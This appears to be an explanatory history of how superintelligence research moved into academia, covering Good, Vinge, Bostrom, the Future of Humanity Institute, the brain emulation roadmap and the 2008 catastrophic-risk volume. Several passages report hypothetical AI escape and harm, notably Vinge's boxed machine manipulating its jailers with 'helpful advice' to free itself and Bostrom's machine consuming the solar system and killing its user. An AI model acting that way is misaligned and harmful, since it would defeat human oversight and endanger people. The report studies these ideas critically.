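# How superintelligence research gained academic standing in the 2000s and 2010s

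## Superintelligence as a subject outside the universities, before 2005

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Researchers ask whether people could build one, how soon, what it would do and whether anyone could control it. In 2000 the few people who worked on these questions did so mostly on internet mailing lists, in self-published papers and at one small private institute. Four events mark the subject's move into academia. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2005, and Oxford University Press published the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. In 2010 an article by the philosopher David Chalmers began a long exchange in a philosophy journal, drawing 26 commentaries. Oxford University Press then published the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. By 2015 the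 subject also had research grants.

Bostrom (1998) had already defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counting scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would excel. His definition left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would be conscious. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

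### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The central argument about superintelligence predates the term. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), while he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

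Good thought the intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or slow, and if each improvement made the next one harder to find, progress could level off. Good did not discuss that possibility. Chalmers later set out the argument in numbered premises, which make such assumptions easier to see. Good did answer an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with merely human-level intelligence would be uneconomic, but thought it fairly probable that the same machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million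 pounds to the world, he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

Good's discussion of ultraintelligent machines fills a few pages of a long paper that is mostly about how brains store and recall meaning. He offered his conclusions as opinions, including that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that few of his colleagues appreciated the article at the time.

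Good had found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave it a wide audience. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his "first in-print fling" with the singularity to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later he spoke at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and named four ways it might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could tie people to machines closely enough to make them superhumanly intelligent, or biologists could improve the human brain. Basing his estimate largely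 on the steady improvement in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because AI enthusiasts had been promising it "within thirty years" for three decades.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point past which existing models of the future stop working. Others have used the word for any technological change too fast to predict. Chalmers uses it only for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, as this report does from here on.

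Vinge went further than Good on control. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but stopped short of its worst consequences, because such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge argued that locking the machine up and using only its answers would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, it would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Competition was also why he thought no law could stop the development of such machines. He considered the physical extinction of the human race one possible outcome.

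The prison analogy has a gap because it assumes that the machine wants to get out. Vinge was more careful about whether the singularity would come. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and noted that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever become aware.

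### Mailing lists, an institute and a journal

Most of the people who took up these ideas in the 1990s belonged to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Some met in the online community of the Extropians. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) lists Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself, among its members. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

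In August 1998, Bostrom sent the Extropians list an entry for a set of frequently asked questions, signed from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. He called for neuroscientists, economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to pool their knowledge on how to make superintelligence benefit people and not harm them (Bostrom, 1998, *FAQ*). That is close to a programme for an academic field. But he also explained in the same message that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences, by enhancing their brains or uploading themselves to computers, so an outsider who came across the question on the list would have seen it alongside that ambition.

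Yudkowsky published on the web. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, he noted that computing speed doubles every two years and supposed that machines of human ability took over the design work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level, though physical limits would intervene. Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, partly from hardware trends, and later marked the essay obsolete.

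In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which first aimed to build advanced AI safely. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) describes its early work. Yudkowsky expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to gain near absolute physical power, so everything would depend on whether its makers had made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. He proposed that it should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He did not specify how much agreement this required.

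Meanwhile, Bostrom (2002) placed superintelligence within a broader class of risks. *Existential Risks* sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It defined an existential risk as one that is global and terminal, where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Among the disasters that could end intelligent life suddenly, Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in rough order of probability. His example is a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. This happens without malice, because the programmers have let a subgoal become the supreme goal.

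Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed early because it could help against other dangers, above all nanotechnology. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, a figure he called subjective, and added that even 1% would justify serious study. He complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

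Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology. He then posted a longer version for comment, and the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* records his suggestion that it might become a white paper for the institute. The paper appeared in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale, in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with transhumanist sympathies. Oxford's repository lists the article as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees as well as the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose. Still, a specialist in industrial or natural hazards would have found the shutdown of a simulated universe ranked third on its list, one place above superintelligence. Bostrom knew that including the shutdown might look frivolous but said that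 leaving it out would be dishonest.

### Exceptions inside the universities

Some academic discussion did take place. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in a futures-studies journal in 1998, mostly calculates when computers would match the human brain's processing power. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5 × 10³ synapses that carry about 100 signals a second, at perhaps 5 bits a signal. That gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached 10¹⁴ by working out how much computing power is needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

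Software was the harder part. Bostrom proposed to copy the brain's learning rules and let a network learn as a child does. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would supply the missing knowledge in fifteen years. His main evidence was the flexibility of the cortex. In newborn ferrets, for instance, the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features after researchers redirected visual nerves to it, which suggests that evolution did not have to wire each ability separately. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, since machines would help design other machines and could copy skills to one another without fresh training.

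The hardware half of the forecast held up well. Bostrom noted in a postscript that by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, but he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had set out only the case *for* superintelligence by 2033, and that all things considered he gave it less than a 50% chance.

The other exception was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999, which Chalmers mentions, and a second one at Stanford on April 1, 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The main speakers at Stanford were Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, according to the announcement Zero Powers (2000) sent to the Extropians list. The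 Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised the Stanford symposium as the best debate on machine intelligence in academia for years. But the debate was narrow, because Hofstadter had invited nobody who thinks intelligence requires a biological brain, as Linksvayer (2000) pointed out on the same list.

Leading AI researchers sometimes dismissed the speakers' forecasts bluntly. Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told another meeting that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports. He did not expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. By contrast, Bostrom had argued in 1998 that every step towards superintelligence would pay for itself, so there was no natural place to stop.

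### The exchange in *Futures*

In 2003 the journal *Futures* published Bostrom's essay "When Machines Outsmart Humans", which he had written in 1999, along with five commentaries on it. Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* answered the critics and restated his three claims: that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that people should therefore give the prospect serious attention.

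Ellen Jenkins agreed with Bostrom about the attention but rejected his forecast. She thought he had mistaken progress on AI's modest practical goals for progress towards autonomous minds, and had confused processing speed with intelligence. He replied that he had used speed only to estimate the hardware needed. Jenkins was most astonished by his view that cameras and robot limbs would give a machine enough contact with the world, because human experience also involves culture and emotions. Bostrom pointed to people with severe sensory or motor impairments, who develop normal minds through channels far narrower than a computer's. His example resolves the concern about bandwidth but is a weaker reply to the concern about culture, because those people still grow up in families and among speakers of a language.

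The sociologist Steve Fuller instead accepted the forecast but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that history is shaped by knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary people would have superhuman computers. Bostrom answered that AI programs are cheap to copy, so many could exist soon after the first, and that even a few could change a great deal through their inventions. The point about copying is good, but his example of such an invention, molecular assemblers that would make almost any product cheaply, was also speculative.

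The philosopher of science Jerry Ravetz argued that anyone acquainted with the failures of large IT systems would soon lose their "fantasies" about ever smarter machines. More complex software has more bugs, which can offset the gains from faster hardware. Bostrom conceded that software was the harder problem, but said the objection applied only to classical AI, in which programmers write out the rules and one error can stop the whole system. Brains work reliably with very unreliable parts, and a machine modelled on them might too. The two men disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine, and neither had a demonstration to support his view.

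Graham Molitor seemed to accept all of Bostrom's main claims. Rakesh Kapoor disputed none of them but objected to the whole enterprise, calling AI "value-less and soul-less" and asking what it would do for the 1.2 billion people who lived on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom thought this set an impossible standard, since a technology that helped even slightly with one such problem would be worth having. Kapoor also brought up Bostrom's part in the transhumanist movement, and Bostrom ended his reply by defending the movement as an effort to steer technology towards broad human benefit.

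Martin Rees, a Cambridge astronomer, was harsher in *Our Final Century*, published the same year. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Burden and colleagues, who quote him, find his scepticism reasonable because the ideas did not yet have a formal framework or observations to support them. Rees's own book was about threats to human survival, so scholars who had never thought about extinction were unlikely to take superintelligence more seriously than he did.

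### How to judge academic standing

One astronomer's opinion is weak evidence of how a whole profession regards a subject. There are other signs of academic standing, meaning the acceptance of a subject as fit for scholarly work. Paid university posts are among the clearest, because the university publicly associates itself with the work. A competitive grant shows that referees preferred a proposal to its rivals, whereas a private gift may show only that one rich person liked it. University presses and peer-reviewed journals have outside readers judge the work, though sympathetic editors at a journal may choose sympathetic readers. Teaching on a subject suggests that the department expects the subject to last. Citations are easy to count but hard to interpret, since a dismissive footnote counts as much as an admiring one. A rebuttal from an established critic is perhaps the most telling sign,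 because the critic has at least decided that the claim is worth answering.

By 2004 superintelligence had been the subject of a handful of papers, two symposia and the exchange in *Futures*. The Singularity Institute, the organisation that worked on it directly, was private.

The standing of superintelligence as a subject also varied by discipline. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether a machine could think, and J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Searle had each published well-known sceptical arguments. Philosophers had shown much less interest in what would follow if machines thought better than people, and took up that question in numbers only after Chalmers's article of 2010. Risk researchers had nuclear war and asteroids to work on, which offered physical evidence such as arsenals and craters, and an Oxford volume covered AI alongside such hazards in 2008. AI researchers resisted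 the subject longest. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that the overwhelming share of their work had smaller and more immediate goals, and researchers with those goals could ignore superintelligence without harming their careers. By that year he had a postdoctoral fellowship in philosophy at Oxford, where he would soon find the money for an institute.

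## The founding and first years of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2008

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s. Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised, and in June 2005 he funded an interdisciplinary school at Oxford with the largest gift the university had ever received. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put the gift at £60 million, or $100 million, while Ough gives more than £70 million. The exchange rate probably explains the gap, because the news service edie converted the same $100 million to £71 million in 2009, after the pound had fallen.

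Martin's gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School. Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005) describes an endowment of £3 million a year, a small central staff, about ten fellows and a group of research institutes. Nearly all the institutes received three years of funding, based on project outlines with clear objectives. Early ones studied ageing, environmental change and the future of the mind. Martin spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", an idea close to Bostrom's existential risk. The School's website mostly gave more familiar examples, such as climate change, influenza, war and volcanic eruptions.

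Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to improve healthy people's abilities. Savulescu directed Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and a programme on the ethics of biology within the new School, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Bostrom took his case to the university's fundraising office. He had already come across Martin, who made a documentary featuring him.

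In a more colourful story, Oxford seated the two men together at a donor dinner, where Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism and captivated Martin. Ough presents this as second-hand institute lore. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. In either account, Bostrom had to persuade a donor and a development office rather than referees in an established discipline.

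FHI received a small part of the gift, enough to employ a few people for three years. The Oxford Martin School continued to support it after that. The School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, but its *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015.

### An institute without a discipline

The fullest account of FHI's early years is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg joined the institute in January 2006, stayed until it closed, and then wrote the report, which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. He is surprised that the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these.

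In 2005, Bostrom hosted the Future of Humanity Institute's first web page on his own site. According to the page, the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It had four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, ways of maximising human potential, the ethics and public perception of enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. The page mentioned AI once, beside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology in the fourth programme. The institute also promised to supply a background missing from bioethics, which already had its own journals and academic posts.

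By October 2008, the institute's stated mission was to "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity". Sandberg calls this wording blander, but it was probably easier for a philosophy faculty to accept.

The faculty had a direct say in who worked at FHI, because outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm, went before faculty assessors in July 2005. According to Ough, he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which draws on archived FHI newsletters, lists three more research fellows by the end of 2006. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under risk and Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics. Sandberg counts only three salaried researchers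 besides the director in these years, so he and these three fellows may not all have been on FHI's payroll at once.

The panels limited whom FHI could hire, because candidates had to make sense to people outside the institute. Looking back over FHI's nineteen years, Sandberg adds that Oxford made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, could write for FHI's blog and speak at its events, but he would have had little chance of a post there. Those who were hired had temporary contracts and did not have to teach.

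FHI's closest ally was the Uehiro Centre, and the two shared offices in Littlegate House for the first years. Members of both groups thought practical ethics covered global policy and the interests of future generations as well as medical decisions at the bedside. On that view, questions about the distant future belonged to a recognised branch of philosophy, and FHI had a place in the faculty even though much of its work was not philosophy in the usual sense.

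The two groups also shared FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, a European study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008 and was coordinated from Bristol. CORDIS lists four areas of work: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and life extension. The Oxford group worked on cognition. The project's researchers were to document technologies that were developed to treat the sick but could also improve healthy people, examine the ethics of using them in that way, and help policymakers and the public understand them.

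The best-known result is a paper that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in the journal *Ethics* in July 2006. They proposed a "reversal test" for opinions about enhancement. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who thinks both would be bad must believe that the present level is about the best one, and should explain why. Without a reason, the opinion may rest on a bias towards the status quo. Philosophers could assess this argument without holding any view about superintelligent machines.

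ENHANCE won its funding through a European call for proposals, which makes it better evidence of academic approval than Martin's gift. But the Commission had approved a study of the ethics of enhancement, not superintelligence. The subjects were related, since Vinge had included biological improvement of the brain among his four routes to superintelligence. Still, by Sandberg's own account, FHI's members set out to produce the "deliverables" the grant required while protecting space for the questions they cared about most.

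### Publications and the search for grants

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI's members produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, and had another 32 papers in preparation. Sandberg takes these figures from an achievements report that FHI issued in July 2007. The finished work amounts to more than four publications a month, which is a lot for a director and three salaried researchers. The total presumably includes work by associates with jobs elsewhere, and some papers must have been under way before FHI existed. FHI also had a reason to count generously, because its three-year grant was due to run out in 2008.

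According to Sandberg, money was short, and members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as research. Publishing many papers was one response. Members also sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Their subjects ranged widely, and Timelines Wiki lists among FHI's publications a volume of essays on the interpreters of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which Guy Kahane of FHI co-edited in 2007.

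An FHI member later made the same complaint more sharply on the internet forum LessWrong, which launched in 2009, in a comment that Sandberg quotes without naming the writer. The member wrote that without enough private money, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this pushed FHI into less important work. The writer had a motive to blame the grants, since they hoped private donors would not hold the scattered work against the institute. But Sandberg tells much the same story in 2024, when FHI was no longer raising money.

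Other scholars paid the most attention to FHI's work on enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg's review of the methods, ethics and regulation of cognitive enhancement appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2009, and by 2011 it was FHI's most-cited article, according to Timelines Wiki. According to the same timeline, the institute's name appears in Google Scholar 16 times for 2006, 29 for 2007 and 53 for 2008. These small numbers probably include the bylines of FHI's own papers.

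### The whole brain emulation roadmap

One early project, on whole brain emulation, did bear directly on superintelligence. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software. Transhumanists had long discussed it under the name "uploading", mostly as a way for people to outlive their bodies. On May 26 and 27, 2007, FHI brought together specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology to work out what it would require. The organisers kept identity, ethics and economics off the agenda so that the participants could concentrate on the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) combined the participants' contributions with a paper the two had circulated beforehand.

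They begin by separating emulation from simulation. Suppose that a brain is in a state x(t) at time t, and that its next state depends on that state and on the inputs I it receives, according to some rule f:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rule F. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if it also works the same way inside, meaning that F is the same as the brain's rule f once each state of the model is matched to a state of the brain.

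No model could meet this definition exactly for long, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until brain and model diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Living brains think coherently despite that noise, so such a model would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have developed.

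The procedure has three stages. In the scanning stage, technicians chemically fix a brain, cut it into sections and image every section under a microscope. The workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less. In the translation stage, software corrects distortions in the images, fills in lost data, traces each cell from one section to the next and identifies the synapses. It also has to estimate from the images how each cell and synapse behaves. This produces a database of the brain's parts and connections. In the simulation stage, a computer applies mathematical models of neurons and synapses to that database to calculate the brain's activity from moment to moment. The emulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but these would take only a small fraction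 of the computing power.

Emulation doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain's parts produce intelligence, so it turns much of the difficulty of writing intelligent software into a problem of measurement. Researchers must still know which details of a cell matter, however. Electron microscopes show the wiring well but reveal little about the chemistry, and Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question whether anyone can work out a synapse's function from an image of it.

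*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumes that the brain has scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, its behaviour no longer depends on exactly what happens below it. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce what a chip does by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies alter large ones. The paper acknowledges that emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect.

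If brains do have such a level, the computing power needed depends heavily on where it lies. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6. The table shows the computing power required to emulate a human brain at each of these three levels, and the year in which $1 million would buy it according to two extrapolations of past trends.

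| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections between neurons, and when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. Their supercomputer trend supports this, but the slower trend gives a date of 2068, which only a project willing to spend $1 billion could bring forward to about 2049. These dates are for hardware alone. Demand from games, business and science funds faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, but nobody had a comparable reason to pay for scanning whole brains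 and interpreting the images automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that progress in scanning and image interpretation is the hardest to forecast.

The report is more careful than Bostrom's 1998 calculation. An appendix lists his figure alongside other estimates, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. Much of the disagreement comes from the level of detail each author assumed.

The report also proposes intermediate tests. An early target is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers had published a complete map of its wiring in 1986 but still lacked detailed measurements of the cells' electrical behavior. A snail or an insect would come next, and experimenters could train it before scanning to see whether the emulation kept what the animal had learned. Mice, larger mammals and finally humans would follow. Sandberg and Bostrom took this approach from the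 computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had argued that anyone proposing an untried technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them.

This made the roadmap useful in arguments about superintelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that AI in general has no clear measure of how far researchers are from success, whereas emulation has a well-defined goal and countable steps towards it. Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014 could therefore cite a route to human-level machine intelligence with explicit assumptions and costs. A critic who thought the route impossible could say which assumption was false.

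The roadmap does not extend to superintelligence. A faithful copy of a person would be about as clever as that person, and someone would still have to run it faster, copy it many times or improve it. The roadmap was also only a modest mark of academic standing, since FHI published it as its own technical report and the text describes it as a first draft. The participants included neuroscientists, but also Robin Hanson, an economist who had written about uploading since 1994, and the nanotechnology researchers Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. Enthusiasts for the technology have continued to refer to the roadmap. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, calls it the first roadmap and set out to publish an updated version.

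### An Oxford address

Bostrom's Oxford affiliation changed how his work looked to people who didn't know him. His 2002 paper on existential risk had appeared in a journal close to transhumanism. Bostrom (2007), in *The Future of Humanity*, still complained that people often treat humanity's future as a topic for idle speculation, but the byline now listed an institute, the Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin School, all at Oxford. The essay then came out in an academic collection on the philosophy of technology. Such an affiliation makes editors and invited speakers more likely to reply, though it is no evidence that an argument is sound.

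For the roadmap workshop, FHI brought experts to Oxford to discuss a subject that few universities would have hosted. It did something similar online. In November 2006, Hanson, an FHI research associate, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* with the institute's support. According to Timelines Wiki, its early contributors included the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz and the philosopher Michael Huemer, alongside Yudkowsky and other veterans of the transhumanist lists. Most of the blog was about rationality and forecasting, so academics could take part without endorsing anyone's views on the singularity.

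Salaries mattered at least as much. In 2003, Bostrom had a fellowship that would end in two years. From 2006, he and a few colleagues could work on large questions full-time, though they were on temporary contracts and had grants to manage. Timelines Wiki records the subjects of some of the posts, and none of these was for work on AI. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had discussed the danger from AI for years and that it was among the risks that worried them most, but that it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". This part of his account is easy to believe, because he was writing in 2024, when the subject was famous and an insider might have been tempted to claim that FHI had put AI first from the start. It also fits the 2005 web page, which mentions AI only once.

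His claim that catastrophic risk emerged only gradually as a main interest is less convincing. It headed the list of programmes on that first web page, and Bostrom named it as one of three streams of work in a speech welcoming guests to the new institute. Enhancement probably came first in practice because it had a European grant and an audience among ethicists. The work on risk reached more academics in 2008, when FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks and Oxford University Press published the volume of that name.

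## Artificial intelligence among the global catastrophic risks, 2008

Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade. They had conceived the book in 2004, when Ćirković was visiting Oxford and FHI did not yet exist. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) define global catastrophic risks loosely, as risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, while one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would. The editors leave the range in between vague. Such catastrophes have happened many times, and their examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Existential risks are an especially severe subset.

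The book has 22 chapters. After the editors' introduction, eight chapters give background on subjects such as cosmology, insurance and public policy, and thirteen each cover a specific risk. Three of these risks are natural hazards, five are unintended consequences and five are hostile acts. AI has one chapter, which is grouped with the unintended consequences, between the chapters on pandemics and particle accelerators.

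Sources differ on how many people wrote the book. The Oxford Martin School's page lists 25 experts, while the Future of Humanity Institute's web page advertising *Global Catastrophic Risks* lists 26. The book's contents page lists 25 chapter authors, including the two editors. The higher figure presumably includes Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword.

### AI beside asteroids and pandemics

Several contributors were eminent in fields unrelated to superintelligence. Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals, had already published a book on catastrophes with Oxford University Press. Yacov Haimes was a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Frank Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in physics. A reader who bought the book for their chapters would find AI treated in the same format as asteroids and nuclear war. Bostrom's 2002 paper had listed superintelligence alongside the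 risk that our universe is a simulation that gets shut down. The 2008 volume covers the simulation argument in a background chapter on reasoning, not among its thirteen risks.

Transhumanists also contributed to the volume. Treder (2009), in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*, points out that fellows and associates of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to the movement, wrote several of the chapters. Mike Treder was himself a contributor, as was the sociologist James Hughes, whose chapter treats belief in the singularity as a modern form of millennialism, the expectation that the present world will soon end or be transformed. Hughes warns that few people can weigh such prospects without bias, a caution that also applies to the volume's most speculative material.

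Bostrom and Ćirković note that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact quite well from craters and telescope surveys. For many other risks, including terrorism and totalitarian government, nobody has comparable data, so analysts must rely on analogies and judgement. The editors call it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks with good data, because that would leave out many of the largest dangers. This is a fair defence of including AI, but it gives no reason to think the danger from AI is large. They write that AI is not an imminent risk and is a more controversial concern than pandemics, but that in the long term it is arguably the main challenge to humanity's future.

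The literature on AI was much thinner. *Literature on GCR*, a reading list on the project's website, has sixteen entries on asteroids, including a paper in *Nature* and several NASA reports. It has four on AI: Bostrom's 1998 paper, Vinge's essay, a paper on self-improving AI by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and the volume's own chapter.

Rees's foreword is mostly about nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology, with three sentences on artificial intelligence. In them he echoed Good's remark about the last invention and wrote that people should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to such ideas. This was well short of an endorsement, but five years earlier he had put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe, and he was now introducing a book with a chapter on the subject.

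### An outsider's two chapters

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI and another on cognitive biases. He and Ćirković were the only contributors with more than one chapter. Yudkowsky held no university post, and *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of the second chapter, gives the Singularity Institute in Palo Alto as his only affiliation. In June 2006, before a university press published the chapters, he posted both drafts to the Extropians' list, the World Transhumanist Association's list and several others, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*).

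The chapter on biases reviews established experiments in psychology and applies them to large disasters. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they neglect disasters that nobody remembers, such as unusually severe floods or extinction. They also find detailed stories more believable than vague ones, although adding details can't make a story more probable. In one experiment, 89% of students thought it likelier that a woman called Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Yudkowsky concludes that people underrate the risk of extinction, which could happen in many different ways, and overrate specific reassurances that depend on several things going right. Detailed stories of how an AI destroys the world can also seem likelier than they are, for the same reason. The chapter also covers hindsight, overconfidence, indifference to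 the number of victims and the tendency of bystanders to leave action to others. Because it summarises other people's findings, a psychologist could accept nearly all of it without having an opinion about AI.

### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky advises readers to learn about cognitive biases before reading *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He begins with AI's reputation for broken promises. He argues that difficulty alone cannot explain it, because building a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, and astronomers have never promised to do it. He blames the ease with which people come to believe they know more about AI than they do, which he regards as by far the greatest danger. He concedes that AI is probably the hardest risk in the book to discuss, since there are no statistics or precise models to work from. He thinks this makes an AI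 catastrophe more worrying, because biases grow when information is scarce. But scarce information also makes every estimate less reliable, including the estimate that the danger is great.

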